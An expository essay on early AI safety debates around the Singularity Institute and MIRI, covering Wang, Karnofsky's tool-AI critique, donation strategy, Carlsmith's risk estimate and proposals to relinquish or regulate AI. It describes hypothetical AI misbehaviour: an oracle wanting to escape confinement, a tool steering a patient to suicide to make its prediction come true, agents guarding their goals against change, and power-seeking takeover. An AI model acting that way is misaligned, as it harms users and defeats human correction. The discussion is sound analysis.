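An AI that followed the more probable view would build the large dam, but the small one has the higher weighted average and is nearly ideal on both views. Dewey had proposed an AI that takes averages like this over a pool of possible utility functions and revises the probabilities as it learns.

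The averages depend on a common scale, which moral theories do not provide. If the wildlife view scored its options 0, 80 and 100, its ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps would stay the same. But the averages would become 6, 36.8 and 40, and the AI would build nothing. *The AI Problem, with Solutions* mentions a possible alternative, Bostrom's "parliamentary model". Each moral view gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. The 40 wildlife delegates might support the others on a different question in return for their votes on the valley. This reduces the need for a common scale, but someone still has to choose the bargaining rules.

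Hibbard also pointed out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Dewey's average over utility functions is itself just one utility function. It adds anything new only if someone specifies how experience should change the probabilities, and it is hard to know what an AI could observe that would make it 70% confident, instead of 60%, that only humans matter.

### Wang's objection that AGI has to come first

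Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University and the chief executive editor of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, thought it was too early for this kind of research. In April 2012, he and Muehlhauser debated the recommendation to speed up safety research and slow down capability research in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012). Wang agreed that AGI was both a challenge and an opportunity and that its safety was important, but he thought the recommendation was wrong.

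Wang's reasons started from his definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources, and he was building a system on that principle. He argued that an adaptive system derives new goals from its experience, and that these do not have to follow logically from the goals its designers gave it. The designers can control its goals only if they control everything that happens to it. Fixing its goals, knowledge and resources might guarantee safety, but he thought the result would be like today's ordinary computers and not intelligent at all.

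Wang argued that a friendly AI would be "mainly the result of proper education, not proper design". He compared designing a safe AI to requiring parents to give birth only to babies who will never become criminals. People would learn how to educate an AI mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", as many parents learn to bring up children, so they would first have to know how to build one. He also doubted that people would ever agree on what goals to specify, and he thought even an AI with perfect goals could do harm through ignorance in a new situation. In his view, nobody had good evidence of the danger, so nobody was in a position to ask others to slow their research.

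Muehlhauser replied by distinguishing an AI's final goals from its instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to something else. He agreed that experience would change the instrumental goals, but argued that a sufficiently advanced AI would protect its final goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it stopped pursuing them. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros.* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would do so, even if they could not predict how.

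Hibbard's work partly supports Muehlhauser. Hibbard showed that, under some usual assumptions, agents that maximise a utility function will not choose to change it. But this result does not cover the kind of AGI Wang expected, a system whose goals change without any decision to change them. Muehlhauser and Wang were making predictions about different kinds of machine, and Hibbard's result could not settle which kind people would build.

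Muehlhauser also replied that much of the work does not depend on the AI's design. People cannot tell an AGI to do what humans want partly because they do not know what humans want, and philosophers and computer scientists can study that without an AGI. This reply is convincing for human preferences and moral uncertainty, but less so for Löb's theorem, which is an obstacle only for an AI that relies on proofs, and for de Blanc's problem, which assumes a goal written in terms of a particular model of the world.

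Wang and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how to treat a danger that nobody yet understands. Wang had written that more research on all related topics was the only way to greater safety. Muehlhauser asked if this applied to making bird flu deadlier, as a virologist had recently done. Some readers disliked the comparison, because scientists already knew a great deal about flu. One thought a fairer parallel would be telling Dmitri Ivanovsky, who discovered the first virus in 1892, to stop until he could show that his work was safe. Another reader responded to Wang's analogy between educating an AGI and bringing up a child by arguing that people are often bad at bringing up children, so if AGI safety really depends on education, that is a reason not to build one soon.

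Wang ended the exchange after two weeks. He thought both of them had made their beliefs clear, and that trying to convince each other would not be an efficient use of time.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky's objections went further, since he thought the institute's research might make a disaster more likely. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute as a charity. Karnofsky (2012), *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, gives GiveWell's reasons for not recommending donations, though he noted that the detailed arguments were his alone. Part of the post criticises how the institute was run, and most of the rest gives three objections to its case for Friendly AI.

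Karnofsky first asked readers to imagine that the institute had a superhuman AI and a formal argument that the AI's utility function was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that switching the AI on would end in disaster, mainly because complicated plans usually fail when people cannot try them out and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai on cryptography, where researchers often prove that a scheme is secure and then discover that the proof was wrong or that their definition of security was incomplete. The AI's values could be wrong in the same way, and so could its model of the world, perhaps without anyone noticing until the AI had already changed a great deal.

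Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected a safer way to use a powerful AI, which he called a "tool". Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than he could. It scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, ignore it or ask for another. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave out the instruction to act. Nearly all existing software could work this way, and he expected AGI to as well.

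Karnofsky distinguished a tool AI from the confined "oracle" the institute had discussed, which is an agent that answers questions but may want to escape. A tool, as he described it, has no wants, so it may answer badly but has no reason to deceive anyone. People could use it to study the problem of friendly goals and to test proposed utility functions safely, which might make all earlier theory of Friendly AI unnecessary.

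He anticipated the reply that some people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do that would not slow down to apply a theory of friendliness, and that the appropriate response would be security measures to stop such people.

Karnofsky's last objection was that the research was too early to be useful. Less general AI might transform the world, or people's ability to study the problem, long before AGI arrived. He had told Tallinn that some of the institute's work was like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. He also thought helpfulness and intelligence might turn out to be hard to separate, since the developers of Apple's Siri could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was to people. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would end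 up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

If both of Karnofsky's estimates are right, the theory has less than a 10% chance of mattering, and less than a 10% chance of producing a good outcome if someone does build an AI with it. The combined chance of a good outcome from the theory is therefore under 1%. Some supporters thought that even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would justify a donation, but Karnofsky and the institute's leaders both rejected this kind of reasoning, so the leaders had to show that his estimates were wrong.

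### The institute's replies

Yudkowsky answered the argument about tools in mid-2012, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He accepted that a tool might be the best design, but he thought it would be much harder to program than a description in English made it sound.

Google Maps works because its makers know exactly what a good route is and how to find one efficiently. A tool for general problems would also have to understand what the user wants, predict how actions would affect the whole world, search an enormous number of possible plans and explain its choice, and each of these steps can go wrong. A tool might recommend a DNA sequence to cure cancer, and nobody would be able to check its reasoning. If its programmers then rewarded it for making predictions that users believed and that came true, it might tell a patient who asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease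 that death was certain and near. The patient might then commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost and make the prediction come true. The tool would cause this harm without any intent to deceive, because it selects its answers by their effect on the person who reads them.

Yudkowsky concluded that safe tools would need much the same specialists as safe agents. He also denied that most software only makes suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically, and trading programs buy and sell shares far faster than anyone could approve the orders.

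In response to Karnofsky's 90% estimate, he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would all miss something fatal. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so. He agreed that choosing the right thing to prove mattered more than the proof itself.

Karnofsky responded in the comments that software developers regularly overcome such difficulties. He would not understand how Google Maps represents a city internally, but its developers had given him a display he could use. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, so it would be much harder to work out why it made any particular recommendation. Karnofsky guessed that its developers did have good ways of finding out and asked for examples of existing software for which his approach had failed,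 but the two did not resolve the disagreement.

A longer reply, Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, addressed the objections one by one. Muehlhauser had already conceded that the institute had never addressed tool AI clearly in writing. He agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and added that, while human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, nothing that exists proves that an agent can stably optimise the world according to a fixed set of preferences.

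Muehlhauser also argued that people would not stop at tools, because agents are more powerful and the incentives to build them would be strong. If the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky's point about reckless developers applies here, since the seventh team would probably ignore a theory of friendliness too. The theory helps only if a careful team uses it first. The institute hoped for this because it expected a Friendly AI to be able to prevent other disasters, including a dangerous AI from someone else.

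Muehlhauser responded to the charge that the work was too early by saying that the institute was not committed to one prediction about AGI. It wanted experts who could judge, as AI developed, which kinds of research were likely to matter. This is a better defence of the institute than of the particular problems it had chosen. Karnofsky replied that an organisation with such a broad mission had to show more impressive achievements, and that even if tools were no safer than agents, there could be safe approaches that nobody had thought of yet.

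The case for waiting became more specific once there was a technical paper to criticise. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, one critic wrote that a self-improving AI could be modelled in many ways, for example as a chess program that adjusts its own rules of thumb or as something like the Chinese economy. The critic argued that if there were ten billion equally plausible models, work on any one would almost certainly be irrelevant. The critic preferred to wait until people could see what AGI would look like, and meanwhile to help sensible people into positions of influence.

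Yudkowsky replied that researchers have to start with some precise model, even one they know to be wrong, because it lets them say exactly what the model cannot do. He would have considered it real progress to list five important properties that his model lacked. This is a reasonable account of how a new field begins, but it also means that the benefit of the early work is indirect, which matters a great deal if time is short.

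### The AI that was actually built

In late 2013 the institute was still pursuing mathematical work of this kind. According to Open Philanthropy's record of that October's conversation, Muehlhauser said that a theory about using probabilities to reason about mathematics itself, which came out of a November 2012 workshop, was being prepared for a journal. Karnofsky asked whether such work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out.

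Companies went on to build AI differently. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, which developers train first to predict text and other data, and then to produce answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks. The scoring rule is part of the training process. The finished network is a very large set of numbers, with no line that states a goal for people to read or edit. It may still behave as if it had goals. Karnofsky had remarked that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, even those of Google Maps, so fitting one to a trained network is useful only if the function predicts what the network does in unfamiliar situations.

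The assumption of an explicit utility function has therefore held up badly, and the two problems that rely most on explicit design have lost most of their direct application. Developers do not ask a network to prove that its successor is safe, and they do not write its goals in terms of atoms. Research on agents that trust their successors continues, but Demski and colleagues still study idealised agents that maximise expected utility. Wang was more accurate in expecting experience to shape an AI's behaviour more than a designed goal would. He and the critic who wanted to wait were also right that people would learn a great deal from real systems that they could not have learned beforehand.

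The problems about human values have stayed more relevant. A company that trains a model on people's judgements has to decide what to do when those people contradict themselves or one another, and how the model should behave on moral questions that its makers have not settled. These are practical versions of questions that Muehlhauser listed without answering.

In the dispute over tools, Karnofsky was right that software could become very generally capable while only answering questions, as the early chatbots did, and that programmers can separate the calculation from the action. But that separation made agents easy to build, because a developer only has to add a program that carries out the model's suggestions and reports back the results. Tallinn had asked Karnofsky in 2011 whether such an extension would not be rather trivial. Companies now offer the same models both as assistants that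 answer questions and as agents that write and run software, largely because agents are more useful, as Muehlhauser had predicted.

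## How the institute ranked donations, strategy research and technical work

People who accepted the institute's argument still had to decide whether to give it money, study the strategic questions or work on the mathematics. The institute ranked these options differently in different documents, partly because some were written for donors and others for people choosing a career, and partly because Muehlhauser changed his mind between 2011 and 2013.

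### The 2011 plan and the advice to individuals

The Singularity Institute's plan of August 2011 has three core strategies: solving open research problems, gathering people and money, and improving the organisation itself. Research is listed first, but only four of the twenty numbered goals belong to it. Of the four priorities for 2011 and 2012, one is research for publication, and the others are outreach and fundraising, a better-run organisation, and the Singularity Summit.

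The institute expected published research to make progress on the problem and to make the institute more credible, which would bring in money and talented collaborators. In December 2011 Muehlhauser agreed with a questioner that outsiders might suspect a lack of rigour, and said in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that he talked "almost non-stop" inside the institute about the need to publish. But of the papers he was working on, he thought only the one on open problems in Friendly AI could count as significant research progress. The others summarised existing work, so they would mainly help with credibility and recruitment.

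The plan also called for a separate organisation to take over rationality training so that the institute could concentrate on Friendly AI. In the comments on *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), one reader asked why the same reasoning did not apply to the Summit. The plan's case for keeping the Summit was mostly financial, since the event was beginning to make a profit, though it also sometimes brought in new researchers.

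If fundraising rose by $500,000 and stayed at the higher level, the institute would:

- hire two more full-time researchers;
- run a two-week summer programme for young people who had qualified for the American olympiad training camps in mathematics or computing, or had shown similar talent;
- offer large prizes for solving important problems;
- invite professors to spend their sabbaticals working with its researchers;
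- hold workshops, perhaps with the Future of Humanity Institute.

All of this would add to research, although most of the existing priorities were organisational. The plan does not give the cost of individual items or estimate how much each would reduce the risk, so donors could not tell from it why two researchers were a better use of money than a prize.

Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, said in a 2011 conversation with Karnofsky that tools for making AI safe were clearly worth more than awareness of the problem. He put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who is simply trying to survive. Karnofsky replied that the question was whether this team could build such tools at this time. A ranking has to account for both points, because a particular group may not be able to do the most valuable kind of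 work well.

In *So You Want to Save the World*, written in late 2011, Muehlhauser advised that most people could do the most good by donating, and capable researchers by working on the open problems. He wrote that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers would have to save the world. Wei Dai later objected that this list left out strategists, and Muehlhauser answered that he had counted them as philosophers.

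Muehlhauser also had a practical reason for asking for mathematicians. A mathematician can quickly show whether they are useful by commenting on a problem that someone has already stated. To judge a strategist, the institute had to wait for that person to read about 500 pages and then talk with its staff for months. Muehlhauser expected that an appeal for strategists would bring in many people who had thought about the subject for only a month. The institute's focus on recruiting mathematicians is therefore poor evidence that its leaders thought strategy less important.

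### What a donation could buy

Muehlhauser's 2012 series, "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", came closer to listing projects with their costs. The largest of its nine proposals was *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, an online encyclopedia with about 110 articles by selected authors. It was meant to gather the ideas the institute had never written up and let readers go straight to the step in the argument they doubted.

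Kaj Sotala, one of the institute's paid researchers, commented that almost any use of money can be made to sound attractive, and that the question was whether this was the most useful one. He asked for short descriptions of the three best alternatives. Muehlhauser promised to describe other uses over the next couple of weeks, and did so in the rest of the series.

Several later posts include costs. In *Building the AI risk research community*, Muehlhauser estimated the cost of a survey paper and of the long-planned document on open problems. In *Funding good research*, he described a grant to the philosopher Rachael Briggs for an introductory paper on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. *Reaching young math/compsci talent* mentions SPARC, a summer programme on rationality for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability.

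| Project | Money | Staff time not included in the price |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki on AI risk | $462,000 over two years | None |
| "Open Problems in Friendly AI" | $40,000 | Two months of Yudkowsky's time, 250 hours of Muehlhauser's |
| Summer programme (SPARC) | About $30,000 | Not stated |
| Paper on timeless decision theory | $20,000 | Not stated |
| Survey of responses to AI risk | $5,500 | 30 hours of Muehlhauser's time |

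The wiki's budget is $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers, $48,000 for staff and $30,000 for design and hosting. Muehlhauser described the staff time as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but his total of 1,920 hours is 80 hours a month. At 80 hours a week and the same $25 an hour, the staff would cost about $208,000, and the whole project about $622,000.

Most of the other proposals on the list for young mathematicians had no price yet. They included printing the first chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story cheaply in Taiwan for university departments, and sponsoring the International Mathematical Olympiad.

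A donor needs to know the benefit of research as well as its price, but the series gives little information about benefits. Comments on the Briggs grant show how hard the benefit was to judge. One commenter calculated that $20,000 would buy about 12 days at his own consulting rates. Another pointed out that the American Educational Research Association paid no more than that for a one-year project. A third thought that a single paper by someone as respected as Briggs would attract more attention from philosophers than dozens of papers by other people. Someone suggested spending $10,000 on a grant and $10,000 on a prize and comparing the research that each produced, which would have been a cheap way to learn something about costs and benefits.

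Commenters also asked whether a new summer programme would be more effective than existing mathematics camps. Muehlhauser replied that SPARC taught different things and put students in contact with the institute, and asked what measure of effectiveness the questioner had in mind. He wanted young people partly because he thought they were better at inventing new mathematics. One reader supported this with a 1988 review that found mathematicians' productivity peaked in their late twenties or early thirties, but then remembered having once cited studies with contrary findings.

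Muehlhauser made a better argument in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. The institute hoped eventually to host a team that would build a Friendly AI. He did not think this was obviously the right plan, but he argued that preparing for it was worthwhile anyway. Preparing meant improving the organisation and finding exceptionally able, trustworthy people who cared about AI risk, and both would be useful for almost any other plan. Almost nobody might already meet all his criteria, so the institute would have to find people with the mathematical ability and train them in the rest. He did not estimate what this would cost.

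Another proposal was to make AGI researchers more concerned about safety. *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers* explains that the institute was studying scientists who had stopped dangerous work or turned to activism, to learn what had changed their minds. The results could have helped show whether persuasion was a good investment.

All these proposals came from the organisation that would receive the money. In *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, a reader noted that other strategies were available and advised people to think of their own before reading Muehlhauser's, so that his ideas would not limit theirs. The conflict of interest does not make the proposals bad. In 2012 donors had very few places to fund work on AI risk. Muehlhauser counted only about four researchers at his institute and four at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, several of them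 part-time, and he regularly recommended the Oxford group to donors. But a supporter of both organisations reported that the Oxford group estimated the cost of a two-year research post at about $200,000. The wiki's budget would have paid for more than two such posts, and the series does not argue that the wiki was worth more.

### The review of July 2012

In July 2012, almost a year after the plan, Muehlhauser publicly reviewed its goals one by one. He had wanted to finish most of them by the end of 2012, though the plan set no deadlines.

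The institute had done well at building itself up, adding half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen part-time or full-time remote researchers. It also had a new website, a working donor database and more productive volunteers, and had obtained lines of credit to avoid running short of cash. Muehlhauser was also pleased with the number of academic publications.

The institute had made less progress on several research goals. Muehlhauser expected Yudkowsky's series of posts on open problems to begin in late August, but a reader was still asking about it in late September. Muehlhauser said of estimating the level of AI risk that "we haven't done much of this". The 2012 chapter and the replies to Karnofsky contained some analysis, and he wished he had the money to hire someone to continue *AI Risk and Opportunity*. This gap was important because ranking the other goals would require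 estimates of the risk and its causes.

The delays were mainly due to the launch of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a new organisation for rationality training, which Muehlhauser called perhaps the most impressive achievement of the year. Moving the training to CFAR was meant to free the institute for research. It eventually did, but in the first year the launch took staff away from that work. Salamon took over the launch, and Yudkowsky helped. Shulman, the other main strategist, took extended unpaid leave for unrelated reasons.

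Fundraising was also difficult. One donor never paid a promised $46,000, despite repeated reminders. Muehlhauser wrote that supporters were anxious for the institute to move from building a movement to research on Friendly AI, and that he had been fighting for this change since he became executive director. He thought that repairing a badly run organisation was necessary but did not excite donors. But one donor replied that recruiting and funding more researchers was very important, and that the institute should do whatever its experts thought best.

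Donors preferred to fund research, which gave the institute a financial reason to favour it, separate from whether research would reduce the risk more. Muehlhauser openly acknowledged this pressure and said he already shared the donors' preference.

### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

Muehlhauser gave his clearest account of the order in which to do things in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, his guide of November 2012. It divides the work into three kinds:

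- Meta-work builds up resources, such as money, skills and a community.
- Strategy work finds out which actions would help.
- Direct work attacks the problem itself, for example through technical research or political action.

He argued for meta-work on the grounds that people can use money and skills whatever they later decide to do. Money also pays for strategy work. But he warned that people around the institute who did only meta-work for a while often never moved on to anything else. He advised them to give a small sum, say $15 a month, to one of the other kinds of work.

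Money stays useful under almost any plan, but a community may grow around one idea and resist giving it up. Muehlhauser acknowledged in his post on the research community that a field can also grow without producing anything useful. Publicity may even do harm. When a reader of the November guide called promoting safety to AI researchers a clear winning strategy, another replied that researchers might believe that AGI would be very powerful, ignore the argument that it would be dangerous, and work harder on building it.

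The case for doing strategy work before direct work rested on uncertainty about which interventions would help. Muehlhauser listed nine proposed interventions, and for four of them he could not say whether people should pursue the intervention or its opposite: regulating AGI, banning it, speeding it up, and speeding up brain emulation. His own recommendation with Salamon, to advance safety research relative to capability research, appears under one of these headings, next to an opposing argument that AGI would be safest if it came sooner. It makes little sense to spend heavily on an intervention that might increase the risk if a modest amount of research could show whether to pursue it or its opposite.

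Whether strategy research is worth funding first depends on how reliable it is. Suppose a donor has $1 million and doesn't know which of two technical programmes will work, only that one will and the other won't. Choosing at random puts an average of $500,000 into the right programme. If $200,000 of strategy research always identified the right one, the remaining $800,000 would go to it. But if the research were right only 60% of the time, the average would be $480,000, less than from guessing. In this example, the research has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to be worth its price.

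The institute had little evidence that its strategy research was this good. In a March 2012 comment on *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, Muehlhauser said that researchers at the two institutes had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy, including a series of ten-hour meetings that January, and had published almost none of it. In April, *AI risk & opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) listed the questions he most wanted answered, such as how to reduce the risk of an arms race and how to make sure that a Friendly AI team kept its altruistic intentions. He asked readers which would be easiest to make progress on.

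Later that year Wei Dai asked why the institute had not produced any good strategists, and whether its staff could write a complete argument for one specific strategy within about two years. Muehlhauser accepted that the work was "bogged down". He thought the wiki might be ready in two years but was not confident. He did not know what its recommendations would be, except that they would probably include Friendly AI research. That answer favoured the institute's own work, although it is reasonable to expect a particular answer before an investigation.

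The guide assumes throughout that AI is the right risk to work on, for two reasons. Reducing the risk from AI could reduce all other existential risks, while reducing those risks could not do the same for AI, and AI might well be the first existential disaster to happen. The first reason is convincing if the work produces a Friendly AI powerful enough to prevent pandemics and wars. It is much weaker if the work produces only a partial success, such as a method that makes AI systems somewhat less likely to cause harm, because that would do nothing directly about a pandemic. It also doesn't follow that work on other dangers can wait, since an earlier catastrophe could end the work on AI.

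### Attempts to put numbers on the choice

In April 2012 Muehlhauser tried to put the whole strategic picture into a probability tree, a diagram that divides the future into branches and gives each a probability. The first branches were the events that might come first. He gave them these probabilities purely as an illustration:

| What comes first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 1% |
| Unfriendly AI | 52% |
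| Whole brain emulation | 7% |
| Some other doom | 35% |
| Something else | 5% |

He planned to add hundreds or thousands more branches, then vary the inputs to learn which actions would most improve the chance of a good outcome. One possible branch was that a private group strongly committed to safety would invest at least $30 billion in brain emulation within 30 years.

The method makes it possible to compare projects with different aims, but the ranking can depend on an uncertain estimate. Suppose Friendly AI always ends well, and a future in which emulation comes first ends well 40% of the time. One project would raise the probability of Friendly AI from 1% to 2%, and another would raise that of emulation from 7% to 10%, both at the expense of unfriendly AI. The first adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a good future and the second adds 1.2, so the second is the better investment.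 If a future with emulation ends well only 20% of the time, the second project adds just 0.6 points and the order reverses, and nobody in 2012 could say whether 20% or 40% was closer to the truth.

Muehlhauser decided that the full tree was too large a project for him at the time. He also worried that so many made-up probabilities might not be very helpful. One commenter complained that he had explained how to use such trees and then stopped. Another pointed out that the probabilities with and without the private investment should each have added up to 100%. A third thought that too much depended on how the first AI would work, which nobody knew.

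The institute already had a higher estimate from the workshop that followed the 2011 Summit, where participants put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch, whether friendly or not, came first. The figure in Muehlhauser's illustrative tree is about 2%, because Friendly AI accounts for 1 of the 53 percentage points in which AI comes first. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since he did not intend his as a forecast and the workshop may have counted partial successes. Wei Dai thought 14% too optimistic and asked whether counting partial successes explained it. The workshop's report acknowledged many shortcomings in how opinions were collected.

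Salamon was also working on a simple model of AI risk in MATLAB. Muehlhauser mentioned it in his July review as one of the few efforts to estimate the risk. Such a model can show what a set of assumptions implies and which of them matter most, but it cannot provide the evidence those assumptions lack.

A LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, tries to calculate what a donation would achieve. It starts from the probability *A* that people create an AI, the fraction *R* of researchers whom 100 good papers in the right journals would persuade to take safety seriously, and the cost *C* of one paper. On the simplest assumption, that an AI is safe if and only if its makers take safety seriously, 100 papers reduce the risk of an unsafe AI by *A* × *R*, and each dollar reduces it by *A* × *R* / (100 × *C*).

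If *A* is 50%, *R* is 10% and each paper costs the $20,000 that the institute paid for the Briggs paper, a hundred papers would cost $2 million and reduce the risk by 5 percentage points. With seven billion people alive, this is an average of 175 lives saved per dollar. If *R* is only 0.1%, it is still almost two. Either would be an extraordinary bargain, but so would nearly any project with some small chance of preventing extinction. The size of the stakes therefore doesn't help a donor choose between academic papers and a summer programme. The donor would have to know how much more one achieves than the other.

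Ten years later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith completed a calculation of the danger. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier steps are true. A summary in *AI Probability Trees* lists them:

1. By 2070 it will be possible to build AI that plans, understands the world and outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks: 65%.
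2. People will have incentives to build it: 80%.
3. Aligned systems, which do what their makers intend, will be much harder to build than systems that only seem aligned: 40%.
4. Some misaligned systems will cause a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. They will permanently take power from humanity: 40%.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe: 95%.

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten gives less than 2%. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses the figures. Such a chain lets critics see exactly which step they reject. But it estimates only the size of the danger, and even a perfect estimate would not show whether the next $20,000 should go to a philosopher, a strategist or a summer programme.

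Muehlhauser was therefore right to doubt made-up probabilities, at least for ranking projects. Without usable numbers, his rankings depended on qualitative arguments. Some of these were good, especially the argument for preparations that would help under many different plans. But the qualitative arguments were better at showing that an activity was worth some money than that it should come before another.

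### The turn to technical research in 2013

The institute began to change its emphasis at the end of 2012. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) announced that major donors would match up to $115,000 in gifts, to raise as much as $230,000 for the research programme. CFAR would hold a separate fundraiser. The web page for MIRI's *Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) now says the plan is obsolete and links to the priorities for 2013.

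Those priorities put mathematical research on Friendly AI first. Muehlhauser explained the change in the conversation of October 2013 that Open Philanthropy later published. He said that he had moved from strategy research to technical research at the beginning of the year, for several reasons:

- Nobody else was going to make the necessary technical progress.
- Some strategic questions could only be answered by trying to build the systems.
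- Technical problems attracted exceptionally intelligent people more easily than strategy did, and some of those people could then think about strategy too.
- Academics took more interest in technical results.
- CFAR, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism, another Oxford charity, were now doing much of the other work.

The last of these reasons is the best supported. Bostrom was writing a long book on strategy, so another strategist at MIRI would have added less in 2013 than in 2011. An organisation can reasonably change its priorities when others take over part of the work, even if its view of what the world needs has not changed. MIRI's ranking was therefore not necessarily right for a donor who could give to any of these groups.

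The argument about strategic questions partly reverses the order of the November guide, in which strategy work comes first and is used to choose direct work. Muehlhauser had already suggested in the comments on the guide that people would learn from technical work how hard the problems were, which designs looked promising and how much of the work ordinary academics could do. A commenter replied that mathematics about Friendly AI would mainly be informative about the institute's own path to AGI, and that there were many others. Companies later built AI by a very different route, which supports the objection.

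Some evidence supported Muehlhauser's hope of attracting able people. Paul Christiano, one of the institute's research associates, was developing the theory of probabilistic reasoning about mathematics and had just presented it at Harvard. But Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the 2013 conversation, thought Muehlhauser was oversimplifying, because people have different skills and mathematicians might not have the best ones for this problem.

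Muehlhauser also made a public case for the new priority in June 2013, in *Friendly AI research as effective altruism* (Muehlhauser 2013). He argued that the importance of the far future is a reason to reduce existential risks and to make other changes that would put humanity on a better long-term course. That argument supports any effective way of reducing the risk, so it does not by itself show that mathematics should rank above strategy or outreach.

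The value of the mathematics also depended on who would use it. Yudkowsky told the group that he had never had much hope of handing some AGI project, thirty years later and just before it destroyed the world, results that would make its AI safe. He said the work did not have to happen "in MIRI's basement", but the developers would have to be far more concerned about safety than any existing project was, and would have to design the system for safety from the beginning. Karnofsky then asked whether MIRI should focus mainly on building its own Friendly AI or on producing research for everyone. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted that every part of a system had to be designed for safety in this way. He asked, for example, why a vision module would be dangerous just because nobody could understand exactly how it worked.

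Steinhardt described a sliding scale between technical safety research and outreach. The more technical research people have done, the later in development they can add safety to a system. Building safety in from the beginning requires less technical research but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade the developers early. If Yudkowsky was right that safety could not be added late, then persuading developers, or assembling a team that already cared about safety, was as necessary as the technical research.

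## Rival views on pace: stopping, regulating, postponing or hastening AI

The Singularity Institute mostly tried to speed up safety research. Other writers wanted to change the pace of AI itself, but disagreed about whether to slow or hasten it. Muehlhauser's November 2012 guide, *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, gives several of their proposals a line or two each, often adding "Or not?" Some wanted to stop or regulate AI. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, wanted AGI sooner, and also suggested using a limited AGI to hold back anything more powerful.

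### Joy and Berglas on giving up the technology

The best-known argument for relinquishment, or deliberately giving up the development of a dangerous technology, is Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* published in April 2000. Joy was an unlikely person to make this argument because he was the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He expected that by 2030 people would be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He also worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

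Joy compared these technologies with nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large plants that other countries can see. The newer technologies would mostly require knowledge, so a small group could misuse them, and some of their products might copy themselves. Joy did not trust the defences others had proposed, since a shield against tiny self-copying machines could be as dangerous as the machines. He concluded that people would have to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, even if this meant not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

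Joy's main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally in 1969, before most countries joined a treaty against them. He admitted that checking whether people had given up the newer technologies would take inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would conflict with privacy and trade secrets. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme.

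Joy most wanted to ban technologies that almost anyone could misuse because they need no rare materials or large factories. Bostrom's 2002 argument against bans starts from the same fact, which also lets almost anyone evade a ban and so makes these technologies the hardest to stop.

The computer scientist Anthony Berglas went further in his 2009 essay "Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren". He argued that natural selection would favour machines that were good at surviving, whatever their makers had intended, and proposed that people also stop developing more powerful computers.

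A limit on hardware would be easier to enforce than a limit on research, because people can work on algorithms in private, while factories for advanced chips are few and cost billions of dollars. Still, a hardware freeze would probably only delay AI, because programmers also learn to get the same results from less computing. If a freeze left computers a thousand times too weak for AGI, and every two years programmers halved the computing AGI needed, the freeze would hold off AGI for about 20 years. It would also deprive everyone of the other benefits of faster computers, a serious drawback for a proposal that needs worldwide support.

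### Regulation

The sociologist James Hughes responded to Joy in a 2001 paper, "Relinquishment or Regulation", which favoured regulation. A 2011 paper by Daley on the hazards of intelligent machines also called for regulation. Regulation is easier to defend than a ban because people can keep most of the benefits. For example, people still use medicines and fly, although governments require companies to test drugs and aircraft before selling them.

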